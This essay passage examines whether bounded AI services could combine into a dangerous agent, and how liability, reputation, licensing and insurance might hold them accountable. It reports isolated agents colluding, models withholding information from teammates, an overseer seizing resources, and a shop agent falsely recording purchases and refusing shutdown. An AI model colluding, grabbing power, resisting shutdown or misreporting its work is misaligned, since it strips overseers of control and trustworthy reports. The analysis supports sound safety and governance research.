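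Critch deliberately avoids calling such a process an agent, but he suggests how someone might define it as one, as a process that runs on other agents and tends to keep going if one of them is disturbed. He thinks making each AI system safe is valuable but probably not enough, and that people also need to reduce the pressure to compete.

Some readers objected that the story rests on an ordinary, unstated failure of control. If a company's AI really served its shareholders, it could compete as hard as anyone and still spend the proceeds on what they wanted, and it would warn them long before the air ran out. Critch answered that boards would give up their meetings with the AI one by one, because every meeting slows the company down. Each board would want the others to keep meeting, but they would fail to reach an agreement, and competition law might hinder one.

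His answer makes it plausible that boards would supervise less than they should. The ending is less convincing, because it requires boards to keep failing to agree when everyone can see the danger. The story is a scenario rather than evidence, and it includes no estimate of how large an advantage a company gains by cutting people out. If the advantage is small, companies that keep people in charge could survive for a long time, as the slower-growing company did in the example above.

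This is still a serious problem for Drexler's claim about agency. He expects competition to help prevent a collection of services from acting as one agent. In Critch's story there is no single agent, and competition causes the harm.

### Are corporations already a kind of superintelligence?

Several writers have compared corporations with the dangerous AI of *Superintelligence*. In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations very old, very slow AIs. The same year, Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, argued that a machine that pursues one goal whatever the consequences sounds a lot like a company. A corporation can outlive all its founders, do things that none of its employees could do alone and replace almost anyone who objects. Many corporations also collect money and influence, which are useful for nearly any goal.

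If corporations are superintelligent, we already know that people can live with superintelligence, though not without harm. But a large group is not always smarter than its best member. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move and voted on it. He won, but said he had never worked so hard on a game. Chess is hard to divide, like the Minecraft tasks on which teams of AI agents did badly. Corporations have a much greater advantage in work like building an airliner, where thousands of people can do different jobs at once.

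The usual reply to the comparison is that corporations are kept in check. Their members think and communicate slowly, the law restricts what a company may do, and rivals take its customers if it performs badly. A company also has to pursue its goal through employees who have goals of their own and can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist.

Not all of these limits would apply to a corporation made of AI services. Its members could communicate quickly, and it could make as many copies of the best ones as it could afford. Services might refuse harmful orders if their developers had trained them to, but a service that sees only a small part of the work may not recognize the harm. Rivals would still prevent one company from taking over everything, at least while they remained roughly equal, but as Critch's story illustrates, they would do little about a harmful practice that helped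 all of them compete. So whatever good record corporations have gives only limited reassurance about AI.

Evidence about real AI agents is still thin and mixed. In one experiment described earlier, several capable models withheld information from their own team although they gained nothing by it, so sharing a goal did not make them act together. But METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that large numbers of agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and acted together. Drexler had argued that designers can avoid collusion because a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose. That may well be true of a translation program, but agents that can send messages and change their plans are not fixed functions.

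Most of the experiments on teams of agents measured whether they finished a task, so they provide little evidence about how the agents behaved along the way. Researchers could learn more by giving a single agent and a team the same target, such as filling a clinic's appointments, and a rule that makes it harder to reach. If the team broke the rule more often than the single agent, dividing the work would have made its conduct worse. Researchers could then apply Critch's idea directly by replacing one team member with an agent that always follows the rule. If the others worked around that agent and the violations continued, making one service safe would not have been enough to protect against the team's misconduct.

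## What holds human specialists to account, and what would hold AI services to account?

Human organizations can also cause harm when each person does a small part of the work. Lawsuits, lost business and licensing requirements limit this harm, but each depends on something about the specialist that an AI service may lack.

### Liability and people with little to lose

People who may have to pay for an accident have a reason to prevent it, but they can't lose more than they own. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that are "judgment proof", meaning they can't pay everything a court might order. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000.

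Suppose a software supplier could cause $100,000 of harm, and a $500 safety check would cut the chance of this from 2 percent to 1 percent. The check is worthwhile because it prevents $1,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the supplier pays for any harm it causes, but a supplier with $30,000 can lose no more than that. The check would save it only $300 on average, so it skips the check. It would need more than $50,000 for the expected saving to exceed the cost of the check.

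Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where only careless injurers pay. If courts consider the check part of reasonable care, a supplier that spends $500 on it avoids an expected cost of $600 (2 percent of $30,000). But this works only if a court can tell what reasonable care would have been, which is difficult for a new kind of AI system.

Judgment-proof injurers also have little reason to buy insurance. If the supplier insured itself for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never have paid. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance leads to proper care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly. If insurers can't observe this, compulsory insurance can make customers less careful, because they no longer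 risk their own money.

Governments can also require a minimum level of assets, though this excludes small firms that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case. They can instead make another party liable, as employers are for their employees, which works best if that party has money and can control the work.

Judgment-proof injurers are generally too careless, but *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses conditions under which they can be too careful. Liability can also fail when injurers have plenty of money, because they have little to fear if nobody can find them and bring them to court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this problem the disappearing defendant in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*.

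### Reputation and the price of a new name

Specialists may also behave well to keep their customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this is enough without courts. In their model, customers can't judge quality before they buy, but all of them hear about a seller who cheats and stop buying from it. A seller that only breaks even has no future profit to lose, so it will sell poor work at the price of good work. Customers who expect this won't pay that price. To stay honest, sellers therefore need to earn a premium above their costs that is worth more to them than the gain from cheating once.

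Suppose the premium is 10 a year forever and the interest rate is 10 percent. The premium is then worth 100 today, so the seller won't cheat to gain 80. Klein and Leffler assume, in a footnote, that a cheat cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. If a new name costs 20 and customers trust it immediately, the seller can cheat, pay the 20 and keep earning the premium, which leaves it 60 better off.

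Friedman and Resnick (1999) point out in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that people can easily get new names online. People therefore distrust newcomers until they have proved themselves. In the example, a new seller would have to go ten years without the premium before cheating stopped being worthwhile, which is hard on honest newcomers. But Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than distrusting newcomers does.

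They discuss two ways around this. An entry fee makes new names expensive, but it also keeps out honest people who expect to earn little. Alternatively, a trusted body could give each person one permanent identifier for each online community, using encryption so that the identifier does not reveal their identity.

### Licensing

People in a licensed occupation must meet some standard before they can work, and a regulator can usually revoke their license. Between a fifth and a third of American workers needed a license in 2018, according to *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect US Consumers and Workers* (2020). The review found no definitive evidence that licensing improves the quality of services, but several studies found that it raises prices and licensed workers' pay, and reduces employment.

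In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) studied more than a million requests for home services, such as painting and renovation, on an American website. Stricter licensing was associated with fewer bids and higher prices, but it made no detectable difference to customers' ratings or to whether they used the site again.

Customers also paid little attention to licenses. The website took several days to verify a professional's license before displaying it, so Farronato and colleagues could compare hiring just before and after the license appeared. The license made no significant difference to hiring, while a professional's first review did. In a separate survey, fewer than 1 percent of customers named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

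This evidence applies better to painters than to surgeons. Farronato and colleagues warn that ratings miss harms customers can't see, and that their data may not reveal very rare but serious mistakes. They also cite earlier studies which found that stricter licensing didn't improve the quality of electricians, dentists and physicians, and sometimes lowered it. One exception was a study of teachers, which found benefits mainly in high-income areas.

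### What an AI service lacks

| Method | What it needs | Does the AI service have it? | Who could supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Assets that a court can take | No | A developer, deployer or user with money or insurance |
| Reputation | A lasting identity and future profit | An operator can rename it in seconds, and the profit goes to its owner | A supplier that sells under its own name |
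| Licensing | A test that predicts later conduct, and a license worth keeping | It can take the test, but an update may make the result obsolete | A supplier that loses sales if it loses the license |

A developer can retrain an AI service after a mistake, and this may work better than punishing a person. But the developer needs a reason to retrain it, and that reason comes from the same three methods.

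Liability can therefore work for AI services through the companies behind them, but not all of those companies meet the conditions. A large developer has billions of dollars to lose, while a three-person firm that rents the developer's model and sells medical advice may have almost nothing, and can close and reopen under another name. As such firms become cheaper to start, a larger share of specialized AI services will come from suppliers that can't pay for the harm they cause.

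Competition may also make reputation a weaker incentive for honesty. If many firms rent the same model and push prices down to cost, none of them earns the premium that makes honesty worthwhile. Clients may also not know which firm served them, because an orchestrator can pick a different supplier for each request. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers can't tell who made a product, poor quality hurts the reputation of the whole industry, so each firm has less reason to keep its own quality high.

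### When many hands produce one harm

The political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about government officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. AI services that pass work to one another create the same problem.

Consider again the hospital where the laboratory service enters 0 for a missing potassium test and the prescribing service recommends a supplement. Suppose a doctor approves it, and the patient's heart stops. The patient's family could blame any of five parties:

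- The laboratory supplier wrote 0, as its specification allowed.
- The prescribing supplier recommended the right treatment for a patient with a level below 3.5.
- The developer of the general model inside the prescribing service never saw the hospital's data.
- The hospital connected two products that had each passed their tests.
- The doctor approved dozens of recommendations that day, and the screen did not show where this one came from.

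All of these defenses could be true. If the family has to prove that a particular party was careless and that its carelessness caused the death, the family may lose against all five.

Dividing responsibility also weakens each party's reason to prevent the harm. Suppose a joint test of the two services would cost 40 and prevent expected harm of 100. If each of the five expects to pay a fifth of the damages, the test saves each of them only 20. None of them will pay for it alone, even though it costs less than the harm it would prevent. They could share the cost, but someone would first have to notice that the test was missing.

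Sometimes most of the blame falls on whoever was closest to the accident. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also turned off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

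The driver was at fault, but she could not have redesigned the software. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

### The law in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive deals with several of these problems. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless.

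Both the maker of a defective component and the maker of the whole product can be liable. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. This protects victims when a supplier has no money, as long as another liable company can pay.

When courts judge whether a product is defective, they have to consider how it might be affected by other products that people can be expected to connect to it. The patient's family could therefore argue that a prescribing service is defective if it can't tell a missing test from a result of 0, because its maker should have expected hospitals to connect it to laboratory systems.

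Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence. If a case is so technical that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving that there was a defect or that it caused the harm, the court must presume either point once the victim shows that it is likely, unless the company proves otherwise.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. Someone who loses out on a job because of a hiring service would have to rely on other laws. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has ruled this defense out. This defense could matter a lot for general models, whose makers often can't predict how they will fail.

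A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's law.

### The law in North America

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. California passed AB 316 in 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Under it, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly to blame. The five parties in the hospital example could therefore still blame each other.

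Air Canada had tried something similar when its chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

American courts have begun to decide how far up the chain responsibility goes:

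- In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a company whose software screens job applicants could be liable for discrimination as an agent of the employers that use it.
- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbot. In 2025, a federal judge let her treat the app as a product for claims about its design. The judge also let her proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.
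- In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury in 2025 held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash that involved its Autopilot software, and the driver two-thirds.

The first two rulings only allowed the cases to continue, and neither established that the company was liable. But they do suggest that a supplier can't always avoid responsibility by blaming the customer who used its system.

California legislators have also considered private certification. Under an early version of SB 813, introduced in 2025, the state would have approved private organizations to certify AI systems, and developers of certified systems would have gained a defense against some injury claims. Certification could encourage precautions that courts can't easily judge. But developers would choose and pay the certifiers, so certifiers might compete by being lenient, which would leave victims with less protection.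 Under AB 1405, a bill from the same year, AI auditors would have to enroll with a state agency, and the public could report their misconduct.

### Insurers

Shavell's remedy of compulsory insurance works only if someone will sell the insurance. Some insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy. But Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the startup Armilla began offering a policy for AI failures through Lloyd's of London in 2025.

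Insurers worry most about many customers making claims at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million and almost never more than $20 million. If all the hospitals use the same model and one fault would affect them all, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion. It then has to hold far more money in reserve or refuse to sell the policies.

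This gives insurers a reason to prefer customers that use different models. They could charge less to a hospital whose services come from several developers, though models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Insurers also need to know how careful each customer is, but past claims about last year's model may not help much in predicting claims about this year's.

### Registering agents and giving them legal status

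Courts and customers need to know whom they are dealing with. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity is an invention. The Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames on its people in the fourth century BCE so that it could tax and conscript them. Companies today have to register before they can sue, but AI agents have no comparable system.

One option is to register every AI agent that makes contracts to a person or company that is liable for everything the agent does. People harmed by an agent would then have someone to sue even if the agent disappeared. But Hadfield and Koh note that the law rarely holds people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent. Employers and clients are usually liable only for what their agents do within the authority they were given or appeared to have. If a user tells an AI agent to go and make a million dollars,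 it is hard to say what the user has authorized it to do.

A register also has to define what counts as one agent, including whether an agent keeps its record when a company changes its instructions, replaces the model behind it or makes a thousand copies. If every change creates a new agent, bad records will be easy to lose, but if no change does, a good record may be a poor guide to the current version. The simplest answer is to attach the record to the supplier and list each version under that supplier.

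Hadfield and Koh also warn that more information is not always better. With a permanent record, one accidental breach could get an agent banned, or a few agents with long histories could get all the business. And if agents can alter their own records, good behavior may become impossible to sustain.

The other option is to treat an agent as a legal person, like a corporation. Victims could then sue the agent, and a court could take assets held in its name. This would help when nobody can identify or control the humans behind it. But a company could then deliberately recreate Shavell's problem by giving its riskiest work to an agent that owns almost nothing. After the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" in 2017, more than 150 experts objected, partly because it could let manufacturers avoid responsibility.

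Requiring a minimum of assets or insurance would reduce this danger. Taking the agent's money would compensate victims, but it might not deter anyone. The agent would become more careful only if its developer had trained it to protect its assets, and an agent with a strong drive to keep its money could be dangerous in other ways. Until somebody solves these problems, it seems safer to keep a person or company liable.

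Hadfield and Koh also suggest a form of licensing that would require particular training for agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure. The evidence for human licensing is weak, which is a reason for caution, but the same weakness may not apply to AI services, because a regulator can test them on thousands of realistic cases, while most human licenses depend on education and an exam. A license would have to cover a particular version, or suppliers could change the system after it passed.

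### The accountability boundary

In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) distinguish two boundaries. The interface boundary is where a user starts a task and where a system routes the work. The accountability boundary is where somebody keeps the evidence, reviews the result, signs it and defends it later. An orchestrator can move the interface boundary without moving the accountability boundary. For example, a lawyer who files a brief in court is still responsible for it, whichever services found the cases and wrote the draft.

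*Going Headless?* predicts that companies will sell a task separately if its results are easy to check and responsibility can pass to the supplier. Otherwise, it expects one organization to keep control of the evidence, review and signature, as when an auditor signs a company's accounts. Many kinds of work include both kinds of task. A law firm might buy research and first drafts from outside but keep control of everything it files.

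Hydari and Muzaffar also describe "rule debt". Suppose a hospital employee writes a prompt that tells an agent which test results a doctor needs to see urgently. The prompt is now a medical policy, but it may have no owner, no record of changes and no tests. A hospital with hundreds of such prompts will eventually have to find them all and check them against its official rules.

The theory helps explain why services that are easy to connect may still not replace an integrated provider. But Hydari and Muzaffar have not tested it, and they chose their examples to illustrate it. Part of it is also nearly true by definition, since an organization that can't transfer responsibility for a task will keep that responsibility. The prediction that the organization will also keep control of the evidence and review is more informative, and could turn out to be wrong. For example, a hospital may remain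 responsible while its supplier holds all the records.

Requiring a human signature gives real control only if the person signing has enough time, information and authority to say no. A doctor who has ten seconds to review each recommendation can take the blame for a mistake but has little chance of catching it.

### Where AI may be easier to hold to account

One advantage AI services have over human specialists is that operators can record everything a service receives and produces, while people forget and may rearrange their memories in their own favor. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that recording the final answer is not enough, because an orchestrator may call different tools each time it gets the same request. The log also has to show which tools it called. Even a complete log may not explain why a model chose those tools, since the reasons a model writes down may not be the real cause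 of its answer.

Investigators can also repeat an AI service's decision, which they can't do with a surgeon's. A hospital can give the service the same case a thousand times, then change one detail, such as the patient's sex, and see how often the recommendation changes. This could provide much better evidence of discrimination than a few decisions by one doctor, but it only works if the supplier has kept the version that made the original decision, along with its instructions and tools.

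Finally, an operator can simultaneously correct or withdraw every copy it controls, whereas a hospital that discovers a dangerous habit among its doctors has to retrain them one by one. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and withdrawing a general model that thousands of services share could do more harm than the fault itself.

An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 showed that these advantages are valuable but depend on the company. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Its cameras recorded this, and Cruise later updated the software in all 950 of its cars. But the company left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators, and in 2024 it admitted that the report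 was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. California had already suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, which probably cost the company far more than the fine.

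## Who combines the specialists, and must the combiner be a generalist?

A hospital that uses ten AI services still needs an integrator to choose them, combine their results and answer for the outcome. The integrator can be a person, a firm or an AI system. If an AI integrator had to know almost everything and plan years ahead, a collection of bounded services could end up with a unified agent at its center.

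### Why founders tend to be generalists

Some of the best evidence about human integrators comes from people who start companies. In *Entrepreneurship*, Lazear (2003) describes a person with two skills who can either take a job or found a business. An employee uses only the better skill and earns max(*x*₁, *x*₂). A founder needs both, because even someone who hires an accountant has to know enough about accounting to pick a good one. The founder earns *λ*·min(*x*₁, *x*₂), where *λ* is the market value of a founder's talent. Founding a company pays better whenever the stronger skill is less than *λ* times the weaker one.

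Suppose *λ* is 1.6:

| Skills | Income as employee | Income as founder |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | 9 | 4.8 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 9.6 |
| 9 and 9 | 9 | 14.4 |

The people in the first two rows have the same total skill, but only the balanced one should start a company. Few people have time to reach 9 in both skills, but copies of an AI system trained to that level would lose nothing by being generalists. These copies might also make integration less profitable. In Lazear's model, *λ* is partly a market price, so many more capable founders should push it down toward 1, where founding a company pays no better than a job.

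The founder's formula uses only the weakest skill, which matters for AI because AI abilities are uneven. If the business also needs a third skill and the system scores 2 at it, the system's income as a founder falls from 14.4 to 3.2.

Edward Lazear (2005), of Stanford's business school, tested the model on about 5,000 of the school's graduates. Of the jobs taken by people who had previously held fewer than three roles, 3 percent were at companies they had helped to found. For people with more than 16 earlier roles, the figure was 29 percent. The link remained after he allowed for years of experience, which matters because older graduates have had more time both to hold roles and to found companies. Founders had also taken more varied courses as students.

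Versatile people might hold many roles and also start companies, without one leading to the other. To check this, Lazear compared the roles people held before a job with those they held after it. The earlier roles predicted founding more than four times as strongly as the later ones, which suggests that varied work prepares people to be founders. He accepted that the evidence was not conclusive, and only 40 percent of the graduates had answered the survey.

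Later studies mostly found the same link between a varied background and starting a company, but disagreed about its cause. In Italian data, Olmo Silva (2007) found that the link disappeared when he compared the same people at different times, so a lasting trait may explain both. Thomas Åstebro and Peter Thompson (2011) suggested that the cause was a taste for variety. Among more than 5,000 Iowa State graduates, varied courses mattered most soon after college, and varied jobs mattered more later.

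People who start companies don't necessarily run them well, so *Balanced skills among nascent entrepreneurs* (2012) examined how new ventures performed. It again found an advantage for balanced skills.

### What managers and firms need to know

Large companies also pay for breadth. Cláudia Custódio, Miguel Ferreira and Pedro Matos (2013) scored American chief executives partly on how many positions, companies and industries they had worked in. Those with above-average breadth earned about 19 percent more, or nearly $1 million a year. The premium was largest for complicated jobs such as restructuring a company or buying another one. However, the premium reflects what boards think breadth is worth, and they can be wrong about that.

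Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt (2001) found a similar pattern in aircraft engine makers, which bought much of their engines' control systems from suppliers but kept engineers who understood them. The firms needed this knowledge because some technologies improve faster than others and a change to one part can affect the rest of the engine in ways nobody predicted. A firm with a stable, well-understood product would need to know less about what it buys.

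Luis Garicano (2000) described a kind of manager who needs less breadth. In his model, workers handle common problems and pass the rest to a manager who specializes in rare ones. Suppose each worker gets one problem an hour and solves 90 percent of them, and a manager needs half an hour for each of the others. One manager can then support 20 workers. If the workers learn to solve 95 percent, the manager can support 40.

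Garicano's hierarchy is useful because people often can't tell in advance who will be able to solve a problem. A hospital could use AI the same way, sending every question to a small, cheap model first and only the hard ones to a larger model. But this works only if the small model passes on the questions it can't answer, and language models often give confident wrong answers instead. An integrator that has to catch those answers needs knowledge of the common problems as well as the hard ones.

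### Do integrators need open-ended goals?

These studies all examined what integrators know, but none tested whether integrators need open-ended goals, meaning goals that more money or power would always help them reach.

The best argument that they do comes from Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight distinguished risks that people can measure and insure against, such as fire, from uncertainty about events with no useful track record, such as whether anyone will want a new kind of product. No contract can cover this uncertainty, so somebody has to bet on their own judgment. In Knight's account, the entrepreneur promises employees a fixed wage and keeps whatever is left. Because that amount has no upper limit, the entrepreneur always has a reason to want more.

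But that reason comes from owning the profits, and the owner doesn't have to be the one who combines the specialists. A building contractor has to know something about plumbing, wiring, concrete and planning law, and may coordinate thirty firms for two years, but the job ends when the building is finished. The contractor's owners may want the company to grow forever, but coordinating the job doesn't require that. An AI system could coordinate the same work while people owned the company and bore the uncertainty.

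### The dispute over the overseer

Richard Ngo thinks an AI integrator may be dangerous even if every service it uses is safe. In *Comments on CAIS*, he argues that combining services for unfamiliar tasks would require a broad understanding of the world, so developers would train an overseer service to do it. The overseer would have to carry out and monitor complex plans, so its training would probably have to reward results over very long periods. If it ended up pursuing goals of its own, it could use all the other services to reach them.

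In an online reply to Ngo, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky but doubted that it would act like an agent with an unlimited goal. He argued that broad knowledge doesn't give a system long-term goals, and that a service can choose rationally while pursuing only results within a fixed period. Ngo objected that such a service would still seize extra resources if they helped it within that period. Shah hoped that no seizure would help soon enough.

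Suppose an overseer could gain control of a supplier by spending 100 and then earn 20 a month from it. If it counts only the next three months, it loses 40 and has no reason to try, but over twelve months it gains 140. The time limit therefore protects people only while gaining power is slow, and an economy run by fast AI systems might need much shorter limits. Replacing the overseer every three months may not be enough. If each new overseer continues its predecessor's plans, and the owner keeps the version whose plans earn the most over several years, the series of overseers could behave like one long-term planner.

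Drexler answers that coordination is a limited task, which developers can divide among services. One service might propose plans, another estimate their costs and a third monitor progress. Ngo expected this answer and thought the real disagreement was whether the divided version could compete. He gave his own essay as an example of work that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how one service would form that impression and another use it. Shah agreed that the crux was what can be divided.

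The evidence from engine makers favors Ngo on this point, at least where technology is changing. Drexler claimed in 2019 that running a chemical plant takes only a little of what its specialists know, but the engine makers had to understand their suppliers' work in some depth. Drexler's position is stronger without that claim. A general language model already has the breadth of knowledge, and a developer can still give it a limited job, as a client does with a building contractor.

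Drexler also expects people to keep making strategic decisions. Some decisions have to be made in seconds, but a company usually has weeks to decide whether to build a factory. Its directors can ask AI systems for several plans and choose one. If the three best plans are worth 100, 98 and 97, even directors who choose among them at random lose at most 3 percent, so competition gives the company little reason to remove them.

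Ngo expects companies to remove human chief executives once they can't improve on an AI system's advice or on how another system carries it out. The company may then give the combined system a goal like "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Shah thought a person could check the system's work without slowing it much. Ngo replied that such a person would be like a board of directors with a finger over the stop button, and Shah answered that people have a good deal of control over chief executives today.

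Drexler's argument makes it plausible that keeping people in charge would take little effort, but their control may also be weak. The directors in the example can choose only among the three plans they receive. If all three make the company more dependent on the system that wrote them, choosing among them does little to protect the company. The directors would do better to get rival plans from a separate system, which is easier while suppliers compete.

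### AI systems that run shops

Controlled experiments have found that a managing agent improves results on some tasks and worsens them on others, but those tasks were short. A few trials have put AI in charge of small businesses for months. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office that consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the stock and set the prices. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

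For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs used newer models and added two agents. One designed and ordered custom merchandise. The other, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and ruling on Claudius's requests to give customers better deals. Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) says the business improved a lot and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

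The chief executive, Cash, probably deserves little of the credit. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each one cost the shop the full price of an item. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the business may have made money despite its chief executive.

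Garicano's model may explain this. In it, passing a problem up is useful only if the manager knows something the worker doesn't, but both agents ran on the same underlying AI model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, neither agent objected. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 law bans onion futures in the United States.

Procedures helped more. Anthropic's instructions made Claudius research prices and delivery times before giving a quote, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. The inventory system showed what each item had cost, and a new tool let Claudius collect payment before ordering. The merchandise agent also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate job. But Anthropic changed the models, instructions, tools and agents during the same trial, and employees had also begun to tire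 of asking for discounts, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to real shops. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run a store with two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. By August, the store had not made a profit. In *When an AI agent opens a new store*, Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund said Luna could do each task individually but "a strategic element" might be missing. Luna resembles the founder in Lazear's model, whose income depends on their weakest skill.

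A café in Stockholm had similar trouble under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff thought they would explode. Any current language model can explain how to cook an egg, so more general knowledge would not have helped much. Mona needed to connect that knowledge to the equipment in that kitchen.

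Andon Labs' businesses use a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). When about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried an agent called Vendo, dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before a conference. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson still doubts that people could run a vending machine business much better than AI now does. But none of these trials compared the same business with and without a lead agent, or with a human manager.

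The trials also provide little support for the fear that an AI integrator will pursue its goal ruthlessly. Andon Labs gave Luna the open-ended goal of making a profit, yet Luna kept an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Anthropic suspects that many of its agents' bad decisions came from training them to be helpful, so a system trained mainly to earn money might behave very differently.

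Vendo refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. This is weak evidence of a drive to survive, because a shop's agent probably shouldn't shut down whenever a customer asks. A request from its owner would have been a better test.

People at Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own policy, then reviewed its recommendation before the employee who had been late lost the job. This is close to what Drexler expects, where AI prepares a decision and people make it. But Andon Labs runs the store as an experiment and can accept slow decisions. A chain that depended on its stores for income would have more reason to drop the review, especially after approving a hundred recommendations in a row unchanged.
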